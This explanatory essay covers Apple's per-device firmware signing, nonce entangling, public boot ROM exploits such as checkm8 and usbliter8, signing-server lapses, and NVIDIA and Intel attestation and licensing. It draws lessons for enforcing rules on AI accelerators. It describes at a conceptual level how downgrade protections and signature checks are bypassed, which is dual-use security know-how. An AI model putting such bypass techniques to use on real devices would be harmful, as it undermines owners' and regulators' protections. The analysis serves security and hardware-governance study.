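Before the A12 chip of 2018, the same stored number gave the same hash on every phone that used the same hash function. Write *s* for the stored number and *H* for the hash function:

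nonce hash = *H*(*s*)

A collector could pick 7291 for everyone, compute d4 once, and request tickets containing d4 for a million phones. Owners would have to set 7291 on their phones only if they wanted to use their tickets.

From the A12 on, the phone first encrypts the number with a key *K* that it derives from the UID, the secret key inside each chip:

nonce hash = *H*(Encrypt(*K*, *s*))

Jailbreakers call this nonce entangling. The number 7291 might now lead to the hash 2c on one phone and 91 on another, and no outsider can calculate either without the chip's secret. This formula follows The iPhone Wiki's *AES Keys*, which places the encryption before the hash. The wiki's page on nonces reverses the order, but *AES Keys* is more specific about the method. The result depends on the individual chip in both versions.

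After entangling, a list of chip IDs was no longer enough to collect usable tickets. Someone now has to learn from the phone itself which nonce hash belongs to which number. An owner can do this. According to The iPhone Wiki, it usually takes a jailbreak, though one program can read the pair from the phone. An owner can also record a nonce hash now and recover the number behind it if a suitable flaw becomes known later.

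Entangling makes it harder to prepare a saved ticket, but anyone who controls the phone can still set a number whose hash they already know. A stronger design would generate the nonce inside protected hardware and prevent the rest of the system from setting it.

### The Secure Enclave and compatibility

The Secure Enclave checks its own nonce, so setting the main processor's nonce is not enough to load old Secure Enclave firmware. People who downgrade therefore usually combine an old version of iOS, approved by a saved ticket, with the newest Secure Enclave firmware, for which Apple's server still issues tickets.

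The combination works only if the old system can communicate with the new Secure Enclave firmware. According to LukeZGD's *Downgrade and dualboot status of almost all iOS devices*, a list updated in May 2026, iOS 14.3 to 15 run only partly on an iPhone 8 or iPhone X with Secure Enclave and modem firmware from iOS 16, and 14.2 and earlier do not run at all. Owners who go back to iOS 14.3 or 15 may lose text messages, VPN connections or Face ID.

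These limits act somewhat like a rollback counter. As Apple changes the Secure Enclave firmware for a model, fewer old systems work with it. There is no evidence that Apple breaks compatibility to prevent rollback, and the limits are less exact than a counter because some combinations work badly instead of failing. They also stop tightening once a model no longer receives new versions of iOS.

According to The iPhone Wiki, the modems in the iPhone 3G and 3GS checked the firmware version directly and accepted only firmware at least as new as what they already had. Later modems required a ticket with a fresh nonce, and some applied both rules. An attacker who defeated the nonce on those modems would still have had to pass the version check.

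The cryptexes in iOS 16 and later have their own ticket and nonce, so someone saving approvals for those versions must save a cryptex approval as well. A ticket that covers only the main firmware is no longer enough, but a complete set of approvals can still work on a phone whose nonces the owner can control.

The Secure Enclave has had flaws too. ios.cfw.guide's *Using turdus merula (Tethered)* describes a tool for the A9 and A10 chips that combines a boot ROM exploit with one for the Secure Enclave. The tool can install iOS versions that are incompatible with all the Secure Enclave firmware Apple still signs. A separate nonce therefore protects against a compromised main processor only if the Secure Enclave has not been compromised too.

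### Flaws in the boot ROM

All these checks begin with the boot ROM, so a flaw there can let an attacker bypass them. In DFU mode, the boot ROM receives the first firmware file over USB, so it must process data from the connected computer before it has a signature to verify. An error in that processing can let an attacker run code before the first check.

The first major boot ROM exploit after Apple introduced per-device signing was limera1n, in 2010. It worked on the iPhone 3GS, the iPhone 4 and other devices of their time. In 2013, saurik wrote that it let people bypass or alter everything that came later in the boot sequence, and that Apple could not fix it. Owners could return to any iOS version for which they had saved tickets.

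Owners still needed saved tickets because limera1n does not change the boot ROM, which nobody can rewrite. The exploit takes effect only while a computer runs it on the connected device. At the next ordinary start, the boot ROM checks the firmware in storage and rejects anything without a valid signature. An owner without a saved ticket must therefore connect the device to a computer and run the exploit at every start, which jailbreakers call a tethered start. An owner with a saved ticket needs the exploit only once, to get past the fresh nonce during the restore. The device can then start by itself because its stored ticket is genuine.

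For nine years, newer chips had no comparable public exploit. On September 27, 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, which affects every iPhone from the 4S to the X (chips A5 to A11). In *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019), the security firm Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to switch to an iPhone with an A12 or later chip. Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which is vulnerable. The firm also recommended longer passcodes containing letters, since a strong passcode can protect data even if the phone's boot ROM is vulnerable.

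An A12 phone was a sound choice in 2019, but its boot ROM also had a flaw. On June 18, 2026, Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) presented an exploit for the A12, the A13, and the S4 and S5 chips in the Apple Watch. The exploit affects the iPhone XS, XR and 11 series, among other devices. A reader of MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) noted that Apple's 2022 Studio Display also contains an A13.

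The flaw is in the USB controller, a part of the chip that writes incoming data directly into memory. The controller stores up to three packets of 8 bytes each, then moves its writing position back by 24 bytes. It also accepts smaller packets but still moves back the full 24 bytes, so the position ends up before the start of the memory set aside for USB data. The controller can then overwrite other parts of the boot ROM's working memory.

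The neighboring chip generations are protected from the attack in different ways. On the A11, the software resets the writing position after every packet. On the A14 and later chips, the boot ROM appears to restrict which memory the controller can reach. This restriction matters most for other chip designs because it limits the damage from undiscovered hardware errors. The A13 has a feature that detects some kinds of memory tampering, which made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

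Paradigm Shift informed Apple before publishing, according to MacRumors, but Apple cannot update the affected ROMs. Paradigm Shift calls newer hardware the most effective remedy. The attack requires physical access to the device, according to Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*. That requirement protects phone owners from attacks over the internet, but it would do little to help enforce rules about AI accelerators if the company trying to escape the rules had the chips in its own building.

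The original usbliter8 code could not simply replace checkm8 because it did not work with ordinary restore software, though it could lower the chip's debugging protections or start a bootloader without checking it. In July 2026, Elcomsoft, which makes software for extracting data from phones, showed how to turn off the A12 boot ROM's signature checks so that existing restore programs could load unsigned firmware (*A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches*, 2026). It had not yet done the same for the A13. The attack needs special hardware, because a normal computer's USB port cannot send the malformed packets it uses.

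### Exploits that nobody has published

Apple released the first A5 device about eight years before checkm8 was published, and the first A12 phone almost eight years before usbliter8. Someone may have had an exploit earlier and kept it private, so these gaps are only upper limits on how long the boot ROMs went unbroken.

Magnet Forensics, another maker of phone forensics tools, sued Paradigm Shift over usbliter8 in July 2026. Magnet alleges that a former engineer disclosed its secret research and that the exploit used this research, according to 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade*. If the allegation is true, Magnet knew about at least part of the attack before the public did. *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* (Chawake, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the exploit taken offline. Removing it could not repair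 any chips, and Elcomsoft had already published its modified version.

A government relying on signed firmware in AI chips would face the same uncertainty. It could count the published exploits, but companies and intelligence services have reasons to keep others secret.

### Downgrading in late 2026

Saved tickets are still useful on many old devices. On chips with a boot ROM exploit, owners no longer need to find a new flaw in each version of iOS to get past the nonce check. The remaining limits come mostly from the Secure Enclave, the modem and the tickets that people happened to save. This table combines the reach of the three boot ROM exploits with the possibilities that LukeZGD listed in May 2026:

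| Chips | Examples | Public boot ROM exploit | Use of saved tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the A5 | iPhone 3GS, 4 | limera1n | Return to versions with a saved ticket |
| A5, A6 | iPhone 4S, 5 | checkm8 | Return to versions with a saved ticket |
| A7, A8 | iPhone 5s, 6 | checkm8 | Return to some versions of iOS 10 to 12 |
| A9, A10 | iPhone 6s, 7 | checkm8 | Return to iOS 14 or 15, or further with the Secure Enclave exploit |
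| A11 | iPhone 8, X | checkm8 | Return to iOS 16.6, or to 14.3–15 with faults |
| A12, A13 | iPhone XS, 11 | usbliter8 | None known in May 2026, before the exploit |
| A14 and later | iPhone 12 and later | None | None known |

Some old devices do not need saved tickets, because Apple's server still signs an old version for them. The iPhone 3GS can get a new ticket for iOS 4.1. Phones and iPads with an A7 can mostly return to iOS 10.3.3, and a commenter on LukeZGD's list offers a likely explanation. Apple apparently still signs that version as a wireless update for devices on much older software, and a downgrade tool uses the resulting ticket for a full restore. The exploit gets around the rule about who may use the ticket, but the ticket is new and genuine.

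The entry for the A12 and A13 may already be out of date. With the signature checks off, the owner of an A12 phone can load an old system's bootloader regardless of the nonce. But the Secure Enclave would still require approved firmware, and Security Affairs reported in June that nobody had demonstrated an attack on it through usbliter8. The likely result is a partial downgrade like those on older phones, where the old system depends on current Secure Enclave firmware.

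A saved ticket has no known use on the A14 and later chips, which are in all of Apple's current iPhones. An owner who wants an older version has to install it while Apple is still signing it.

The attacks differ most in whether Apple could protect devices it had already sold. Apple could fix errors in the later bootloaders and the operating system with an update, but errors in the boot ROM remained until the owner replaced the device.

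| Attack | Broken assumption | Remedy | Could Apple repair devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 5 re-restore | A restore always requires a ticket for the current nonce | iOS 6 stops restores without a ticket and checks file types | Yes, if the owner updated |
| Repeated nonces | The device never generates the same nonce twice | A better source of random numbers | Only where updatable software generates the nonce |
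| Tickets without a nonce, iOS 9 | Every ticket contains a nonce | Treat a missing nonce as a mismatch | Yes, on devices that could move beyond iOS 9 |
| iPad 2 detour through iOS 4 | Every bootloader the device accepts checks the nonce | A boot ROM that requires the new ticket format | No |
| Setting the nonce (Prometheus) | Software on the phone cannot choose the nonce | Fixes for the flaws that give control; nonce entangling from the A12 | Partly: updates fix the flaws, but entangling needs a new chip |
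| limera1n, 2010 | The boot ROM handles USB data safely | A corrected boot ROM in later chips | No |
| checkm8, 2019 | The boot ROM handles USB data safely | A corrected boot ROM from the A12 | No |
| usbliter8, 2026 | The USB controller writes only to its own memory | Memory restrictions in the boot ROM from the A14 | No |

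## What owners lose when the signer fails or refuses

An owner restoring an iPhone depends on Apple's server to sign the tickets during the restore. On models with an A14 or later chip, there is no known way around this. If the server fails or refuses to sign, the owner cannot repair the phone's software, even with a genuine copy of the firmware.

### The lapse of July 2026

On July 8, 2026, Aaron Perris posted on X that Apple had begun to stop signing old iOS versions for several old devices. Most were the newest versions those devices could run, so owners had no other version to install.

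MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Ability to Restore iPhone 5c, iPad Mini, and More* described a narrower change. Apple was still signing the iOS versions themselves, but not the baseband firmware for the devices' cellular modems. A restore needs both approvals, so it failed anyway. Owners of iPads without a modem could still restore them. MacRumors listed these blocked installations (GSM and CDMA are two older kinds of mobile network):

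| Cellular model | Wireless installations | Restores by cable |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4 (CDMA) | None listed | iOS 7.1.2 |
| iPhone 4S | iOS 6.1.3, 8.4.1 | iOS 9.3.5, 9.3.6 |
| iPhone 5 | iOS 8.4.1 | iOS 10.3.3, 10.3.4 |
| iPhone 5c | None listed | iOS 10.3.3 |
| iPad 2 (CDMA) | iOS 6.1.3, 8.4.1 | iOS 9.3.5, 9.3.6 |
| iPad, 3rd generation | iOS 8.4.1 | iOS 9.3.5, 9.3.6 |
| iPad, 4th generation | iOS 8.4.1 | iOS 10.3.3, 10.3.4 |
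| iPad mini | iOS 8.4.1 | iOS 9.3.5, 9.3.6 |

Apple had kept signing iOS 8.4.1 because some devices had to install it before they could update to iOS 9. This also let their owners go back to iOS 8.4.1 after updating.

Working devices kept working during the lapse, since they can start without contacting Apple, but owners lost the ability to repair them. One MacRumors reader asked about a phone given to a child who sets a passcode nobody knows. The usual remedy is to erase the phone with a restore, which would have failed then.

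Apple fixed the iPhone 5c by noon on July 9 and all the other devices by 12:24 p.m., according to MacRumors. The lapse therefore lasted almost 24 hours from Mendes's report, plus however long it took Perris to notice it. The times in IT之家's *现已恢复：苹果一度让部分老 iPhone / iPad 无法还原、刷机，涵盖 iOS 6-iOS 10* (2026) could be read as a lapse of about 31 hours, but they are unreliable. The article puts the start at 5:31 a.m. on July 9 in California and converts this to 8:31 p.m. on July 8 in Beijing, which is a day off. The California date can't be right, because Mendes had reported the lapse the afternoon before. MacRumors may have published its own article at 5:31 a.m., since a reader commented on it at 5:38 a.m.

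None of these reports contains an explanation from Apple. Gizchina's *Apple Just Fixed a Glitch That Bricked Legacy iPhones and iPads* (2026) states that Apple blocked the signatures "accidentally", but cites no evidence. An accident is still the most likely explanation, because Apple reversed the change within about a day and refusing to sign the newest version a device can run does not prevent downgrades.

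Some readers feared that Apple had done it on purpose. One wrote that Apple could make a device unusable years later by blocking a restore the device needed. Another replied that Apple could just as easily stop signing software for the iPhone 17. They were right that Apple can do these things, but they had no evidence that it had acted deliberately.

### If Apple ended the service

A permanent shutdown would put every iPhone in the position of those old models. Working phones would still start, but they would get no more system updates, so newly discovered flaws would go unpatched. Each phone would work until it first needed a restore.

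Suppose that a share *p* of the remaining phones needs a restore each year. After *t* years, the share still working would be

(1 − *p*)ᵗ

If *p* were 2 percent, about 82 percent of the phones would still work after ten years, ignoring other causes of failure. The 2 percent is invented, but it illustrates how slowly a shutdown would take effect. A government could not quickly disable a rival's AI accelerators by switching off a signer of this kind.

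Apple could not remove the nonce check from the boot ROMs of devices it has already sold, but it could in principle publish the private key that signs tickets for a retired chip. Most of Apple's signing certificates are limited to one type of chip, so phones with other chips would stay protected. Owners of the old phones, and anyone who stole one, could then approve restores themselves.

A maker of AI accelerators could promise customers that it would publish its signing key if it went out of business. But if the tickets also enforced limits on how customers used the chips, publishing the key would let every customer remove those limits. The maker would need to hand the key to a trusted successor instead.

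### Updating on an isolated network

Some organizations keep their computers on networks with no internet connection so that outsiders cannot reach them. These organizations cannot update Apple devices entirely inside such a network. Apple requires an internet connection even for older Intel Macs with its T2 security chip.

Storing the update locally doesn't solve this. A Mac with Apple's Content Caching feature can keep one copy of an update for all the iPhones and iPads in an office, but Apple notes that the devices must still contact its servers to finish the update. Each device needs its own ticket, and nobody can request a usable one until the device has generated its nonce.

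The organization therefore has to open a connection to Apple for the update or take the devices somewhere that has one. In a restore by cable, only the computer needs to be online.

The protocol's design would also allow someone to copy the request onto a storage device, send it from a connected computer, and bring back the ticket. This would take special software, and the phone would have to keep the same nonce the whole time.

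Sending signing requests by courier might suit an isolated AI data center better than a phone owner. Each request contains hashes and identification numbers but no customer data, and security staff could inspect it before it left the building. The signer would still learn which chips the data center was updating, and roughly when.

### Demand on release days

Because each ticket needs a fresh nonce, Apple can't prepare tickets before it releases a new version. If ten million phones updated within a day, the server would have to sign an average of about 116 main tickets per second, and more at busy times. Tickets for modems and some other parts would add to that.

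An overloaded signing server would do the most harm to people trying to restore a phone that no longer starts. Their phones are useless until the server responds, whereas a phone waiting for an update keeps running the old version and can try again later. A signer for AI accelerators could reduce this harm by handling repairs before routine updates. Operators could also update in stages, so that a delay would never take all their chips out of service at once.

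### Old versions signed by mistake

A signer can also approve software that it should refuse. MacRumors' *Apple Accidentally Allowed Downgrades All the Way Back to iOS 6* (2018) describes such a case. Late on January 10, 2018, Apple stopped signing every iOS version for some old devices. According to AppleInsider's *Apple servers briefly enabled signing of older iOS firmwares*, these included the iPhone 4S, the first three generations of the iPad, the iPad mini and two iPod touch models. The server then began signing versions that Apple had withdrawn long before, some more than four years old. MacRumors suspected that someone at Apple had made the second mistake while correcting the first.

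The reports disagree about which versions the server signed. MacRumors gives a range from iOS 6 to 11.1.2. iClarified's *Apple is Currently Signing Various iOS 6 to iOS 10 Firmware Versions* (2018) lists ten versions from 6.1.3 to 10.3.3 and says the oldest available version of iOS 11 was 11.2. The difference mattered to jailbreakers because a jailbreak existed for 11.1.2. iClarified's list is more specific, though the set of signed versions may have changed during the night.

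Apple stopped signing the older iOS updates again after a few hours. 9to5Mac's *Apple servers currently signing older iOS updates* first called the change a possible bug and later said it was accidental. AppleInsider thought a bug or an employee's mistake was highly likely. Apple had not commented when these reports appeared, so the explanation is inferred from how quickly it reversed the change.

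Some owners downgraded in time, including a Reddit user quoted by MacRumors who put a parent's slow iPhone 5s and iPad mini 2 back on iOS 7.1.1. But not everyone who installed an old version could use it. One forum reader's iPhone 5 would not activate on iOS 8.4.1. Activation is a separate step in which Apple's servers approve a phone during setup. Another reader said that phones activated on iOS 10 could not activate on earlier versions. If that is right, Apple's activation service limited the damage from the signing error.

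*Running Old iOS Versions* (Tsai, 2018) quotes the developer Steve Troughton-Smith, who was annoyed to learn that Apple could allow old versions just by flipping a switch. Developers had asked for years to be able to install them on test devices.

A mistaken refusal ends when the server resumes signing, but a mistaken approval has lasting effects because tickets don't expire. A phone that went back to iOS 7 that night could keep running it indefinitely. Anyone who saved tickets during those hours could also use them later on a phone whose nonce they could set.

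The same mistake with AI accelerators could be much more serious. If a signer approved old firmware that lacked some restriction, an operator with automated tools might reinstall it on thousands of chips before anyone noticed. Refusing further requests would not restore the restriction on those chips. A rollback counter in each chip would block the old firmware if the maker had already raised the counter.

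### The Italian decision on slowed iPhones

The mistake also let some owners avoid a disputed slowdown. Starting with iOS 10.2.1, Apple slowed down iPhones with worn batteries to prevent unexpected shutdowns. MacRumors noted that, for a few hours, owners of an iPhone 6 or later could return to versions without this change.

Also on January 10, Italy's competition authority (AGCM) notified Apple that it had opened an investigation into the updates, according to a French translation of its decision. It based the case on four articles of the Italian Consumer Code. Article 20 prohibits commercial practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort an average consumer's economic decisions. Articles 21 and 22 cover misleading statements and omissions. Article 24 covers aggressive practices, which restrict a consumer's freedom of choice through undue pressure.

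The AGCM suspected that Apple had offered the updates without warning that they could make a phone slower or less capable. Without that warning, consumers might have made an economic choice they would otherwise have avoided. The authority based the charge of aggressive conduct on how Apple had urged people to update.

In October 2018, it found that Apple had violated all four articles. iClarified's *Italy Fines Apple 10 Million Euros for Throttling iPhones* (2018) reports two central findings, that Apple had induced customers to install the updates without telling them enough about the effects and that it had given them no way to recover full performance. Marco Cappai, writing in the Italian legal journal *Giustizia Insieme*, adds that the updates came shortly before the phones' two-year legal guarantee ran out and that customers could not uninstall them.

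Half of the fine was for the updates, and half was for failing to give customers clear information about maintaining and replacing batteries. Apple also had to post a notice about the updates on its Italian homepage, as Apple World Today's *Apple Italy’s homepage must post a notice about iOS updates* reports. Apple challenged the fine but failed to overturn it, according to a later Apple World Today report.

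The decision does not give iPhone owners a general right to install old software. The inability to uninstall updates was probably not essential to the violation, since the AGCM also fined Samsung 5 million euros over its updates and Cappai mentions this inability only in Apple's case. But it made the missing warning more harmful, because Apple's customers could not try an update and then undo it. They had to decide beforehand, without the information they needed.

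Apple blocks old versions to prevent downgrade attacks. This is a good argument against letting anyone holding an iPhone 6 reinstall an unpatched iOS 10.1. But Apple could have met the Italian objections without allowing such downgrades, by warning owners before the update or letting them turn off the slowdown.

The security argument against downgrades is weaker when the older version still receives security fixes. In a comment on AppleInsider's report about the 2018 mistake, one reader proposed that Apple let owners return to an earlier system and keep patching that system for four years. Apple now does part of this. It still patches iOS 26, but it does not offer owners of phones running iOS 27 a way back to it. Allowing the downgrade would require some testing and customer service from Apple, but known flaws that it had fixed in both versions would stay fixed.

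## What AI accelerators and servers already check

NVIDIA's GPUs, which many AI data centers use as accelerators, already run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But like Apple before 2009, NVIDIA signs each version once for all chips of a type, rather than approving each installation. Recent GPUs can also prove their identity and report which firmware they are running, although the response to a bad report is mostly up to whoever requested it.

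### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

The Linux kernel's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a guide for programmers, explains how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations start up:

1. As soon as the GPU has power, a small security processor inside it starts from its own boot ROM, independently of the server's main processor.
2. The driver, the software on the server that operates the GPU, waits for this to finish. It then sends the security processor the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature.
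3. The security processor verifies the signature and starts that firmware.
4. That firmware verifies and starts the GPU's main management firmware.

The public key in step 2 comes from the same place as the firmware, so the security processor must also check that the key is NVIDIA's, presumably against a value fixed in the chip. The kernel guide doesn't describe that check, but *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

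This check can stop a GPU from starting, but the signature is not specific to an individual GPU. The driver takes it from the firmware file, and the message in step 2 contains neither a chip ID nor a nonce, so the same file passes the signature check on every GPU of that type. NVIDIA also cannot withdraw a version by refusing signing requests, as Apple does, because GPU owners don't have to make any.

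The GPU receives part of its firmware from the server each time it starts, whereas an iPhone starts from its own storage. The server's operator could supply an old version, so the GPU needs its own way to reject old versions.

### What blocks old versions

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts a customer's data and programs so that the company running the server can't read them. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks this mode should withstand, but they don't explain how the GPU blocks it.

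NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that on HGX Hopper systems, which combine several GPUs, NVIDIA does not support going back to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use the confidential mode with 1.8.0 or later. This could mean that the hardware refuses the old firmware, perhaps because of a rollback counter in fuses, or only that NVIDIA won't help if something goes wrong. In the second case, a company might still be able to downgrade to escape a rule in newer firmware.

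NVIDIA documents another method for its network hardware, which connects the GPUs in a data center. NVIDIA says its adapters from the ConnectX-4 onward verify the signature on new firmware and disable the commands that could write directly to the chip's storage. According to its instructions, the configuration tool can also load a list of forbidden firmware versions, with room for 32 entries.

Such a list can block one version and allow an older one, as Apple's server can, and the device can apply it without a network connection. But like the revocation list on PCs, it has to be updated, and an operator who wanted to keep an old version would have no reason to install the updates.

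### Reports about a running chip

Attestation reverses the roles in an iPhone restore. An outside party generates the nonce, the chip signs it together with a report about itself, and that party decides what to do.

Each recent NVIDIA GPU has its own identity key in fuses, and NVIDIA runs a certificate system for the identities of its devices. With a GPU that is running in confidential mode, a check goes roughly like this:

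1. The person or program doing the check, called the verifier, picks a nonce and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns a signed report with the nonce and measurements, which are mostly hashes of its firmware and settings.
3. The verifier uses NVIDIA's certificates to confirm that the signature comes from a genuine NVIDIA GPU.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has published and signed for each version of the driver and firmware.
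5. It asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates involved has been revoked.

Besides the version, the result includes the GPU's model and unique identifier, whether secure boot is on, and the state of the debugging functions, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. Other companies can build on these checks. For example, Intel's attestation service sends a GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for verification and copies the results into its own signed statement.

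Step 5 gives NVIDIA something close to Apple's power to close a signing window. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked status means the driver or the GPU's startup firmware is "no longer usable", and that the user must switch to another version. Unlike Apple's refusal to sign, revocation also affects GPUs already running that version, because they will fail their next check.

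However, failing the check does not turn the GPU off. For certain Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA introduced a repair that burns fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels. The repair changed the measurements, and with some driver versions the repaired GPUs failed attestation. NVIDIA told customers that these failures were not a security problem and that the GPUs could keep operating normally. If a failed check had shut the GPU down, the repair would have disabled working hardware. A maker that wanted failed attestation to shut down its chips would have to keep its reference values correct through every repair and product change.

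The answer about revocation also has to be recent, or someone could replay one from before the revocation. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists a nonce as an optional part of the request, and its sample command leaves it out. Answers of this type usually contain an expiration date, but a verifier that doesn't use a nonce could accept an outdated answer until that date.

Verification normally requires a network connection too. NVIDIA's verification software fetches reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA even when a customer runs it locally. Isolated data centers therefore face a problem like the one isolated networks have with Apple's updates.

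### Who can make the report matter

In confidential mode, the driver and the GPU first agree on a secret key for their connection, and the customer's programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Both sides also count the messages they exchange, and the receiver uses its own count to decrypt each one, so a replayed message fails because the count has changed. NVIDIA's GPUs can therefore already reject stale messages, but NVIDIA uses this to protect customers' data, not to approve firmware.

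Confidential computing mode protects a customer renting a GPU against the company that operates it. It is much less useful against an operator who owns the GPU and runs its own programs, because the operator can leave the mode off. The kernel guide lists confidential computing among the settings that software can change without a firmware update, along with memory error correction and the links between GPUs.

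NVIDIA also doesn't claim to protect against every owner. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the mode addresses "basic physical attacks", such as reading the signals between the GPU and the rest of the server, but not sophisticated ones. A cloud customer may accept that because the cloud company has its reputation to lose, but a government that suspected the chips' owner could not.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that enforcement built into the chip is among the least mature mechanisms and among those an international treaty would need most.

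Apple also uses attestation to control which servers receive user data. Its Private Cloud Compute servers, which contain Apple chips, handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple records the software for these servers in a public log. It can add entries to the log but cannot quietly remove them. Before sending a request, a phone checks the server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. A server with unlisted software might still start, but it would not receive any user data.

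The log guards against Apple secretly signing special firmware for one server. That server would accept the ticket because the signature would be genuine, but phones would not send it their data unless Apple also put the firmware in the log, where researchers could find it. The log has to identify software by what all servers have in common, because each server's ticket is different.

All attestation depends on accurate measurements. An attacker who controls the first code a chip runs might be able to make the chip report the hash of genuine firmware while running something else. In the A13 and later chips, Apple's Secure Enclave has a defense against a related attack. Separate hardware called the Boot Monitor resets the Secure Enclave's processor, hashes the firmware that the boot ROM has loaded, and only then lets it run. The chip derives some encryption keys from that hash. Apple designed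 this to work even if the Secure Enclave's boot ROM has a flaw, so altered firmware should not get the genuine version's keys. AI chips could protect their attestation keys in the same way.

### The driver that NVIDIA could not take back

In 2021 NVIDIA learned how hard it is to withdraw software whose signature works on every chip of a model. People mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many of its graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for the GeForce RTX 3060, a card due on February 25, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. NVIDIA would sell miners a separate line of chips without display outputs.

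The mining limit was in the driver, which runs on the owner's computer, so NVIDIA had to stop owners from altering or replacing the driver. NVIDIA told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit (*Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*).

The limit failed without anyone breaking the handshake. In March, NVIDIA gave developers and Windows testers a driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the limit. Two German-language technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the card mined at full speed with this driver. NVIDIA said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and removed it from distribution.

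Smith (2021) explains in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that by then so many people had copies of the driver that NVIDIA could not stop them from sharing it. The RTX 3060 accepted the driver because NVIDIA had signed it, and the driver had no expiry date. Smith expected Windows users to be able to mine with it indefinitely. A card without the mining limit could earn a miner about $5 a day at the time.

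The damage was limited, partly because this driver was for Windows and large mining companies preferred Linux. Some of NVIDIA's other checks also still worked. For example, the driver checked how the card was connected to the computer, because miners often attach many cards through narrow connections that gamers would not use.

When a reader asked why miners couldn't have used an older driver from the start, Smith replied that every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limit. NVIDIA had introduced the restriction together with the card, so there was no unrestricted version to go back to. Most AI accelerators now in use would not have that advantage.

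Suppose NVIDIA had sold 100,000 of these cards, and 2,000 owners installed the faulty driver before NVIDIA noticed the mistake. With one signature valid for the whole model, all 100,000 owners could use the driver once they found a copy. If each card had required its own approval with a fresh nonce, NVIDIA could have refused the other 98,000. The first 2,000 would have kept the driver unless their approvals expired or the cards needed a new approval at every start.

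### What NVIDIA changed in later cards

NVIDIA could not fix the RTX 3060 cards it had already sold, so it changed later ones. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required driver 466.27 or newer. Nothing on the box distinguished these cards from the earlier ones.

NVIDIA did not publish how this worked. Smith's educated guess was that NVIDIA had burned one or more fuses in the new chips to make them reject the old startup firmware. The new startup firmware then rejected old drivers, and the new driver applied the mining limit. If Smith is right, NVIDIA used a form of rollback counter and started the new cards at a higher number.

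A simple comparison of driver versions would have failed. Version 466.27 was newer than 470.05 despite its lower number, because NVIDIA develops several series of drivers in parallel. Under the rule that a version must be at least 466.27, the card would have accepted the faulty driver, since

470.05 ≥ 466.27

The cards must therefore have used some other test, perhaps a separate security number like Android's.

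Later that month NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, models that had originally shipped without it. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that the new cards' firmware required driver 466.71 or later, so owners could not avoid the limit by installing an older driver. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the change would not affect cards people had already bought. NVIDIA had the new cards labeled "Lite Hash Rate" so buyers could tell them apart.

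Miners eventually got around the limit on these cards as well. In October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that a new driver no longer contained the limit, based on one user's test in which an RTX 3080 Ti mined at double its usual speed. TechPowerUp noted that special mining programs could already reach that speed. Per-chip approval would not have stopped those programs, because they worked with drivers that NVIDIA had approved and got around the test that decided what counted as mining.

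### Intel's licenses for one processor

Intel built a system that comes closer to Apple's, although it controlled features and not firmware versions. It sold some server processors with parts switched off, among them circuits that speed up encryption, data compression and database searches. Through a program called Intel On Demand, a customer could later pay to turn them on. Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* describes how this worked on its servers:

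1. The customer ordered a feature and received an authorization code by email.
2. The customer read the processor's identification number, the PPIN (Protected Processor Inventory Number), from the server.
3. On Lenovo's website, the customer entered the code, the PPIN and the server's type and serial number, and downloaded an activation key for that processor.
4. The customer installed the key and switched the server off and on again.

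The processor checked the license itself. According to the Linux kernel's *sysfs-driver-intel_sdsi* (2022), software stored a certificate in the processor, which then used it to validate the license and changed its own configuration. The feature became fully active after a complete restart. If a customer installed a key for another processor, the server reported an invalid PPIN, according to Lenovo's *Using Intel® on Demand* (2024).

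Neither guide mentions a nonce, and a permanent license hardly needs one. Someone who replays an old license on the same processor gets only a feature the customer has already paid for. A nonce becomes important when the maker may want to revoke a permission.

Intel On Demand did little to revoke licenses, as Lenovo's procedure for replacing a broken processor shows. The customer entered the PPINs of the old and new processors and received a new key. No step removed the license from the old processor, so Lenovo apparently relied on it being broken. Customers could upload a signed report of the licenses on a processor, but Lenovo described this as optional. If AI chips were licensed this way under a legal limit, a dishonest owner could report working chips as broken and collect extra licenses, unless the old licenses expired.

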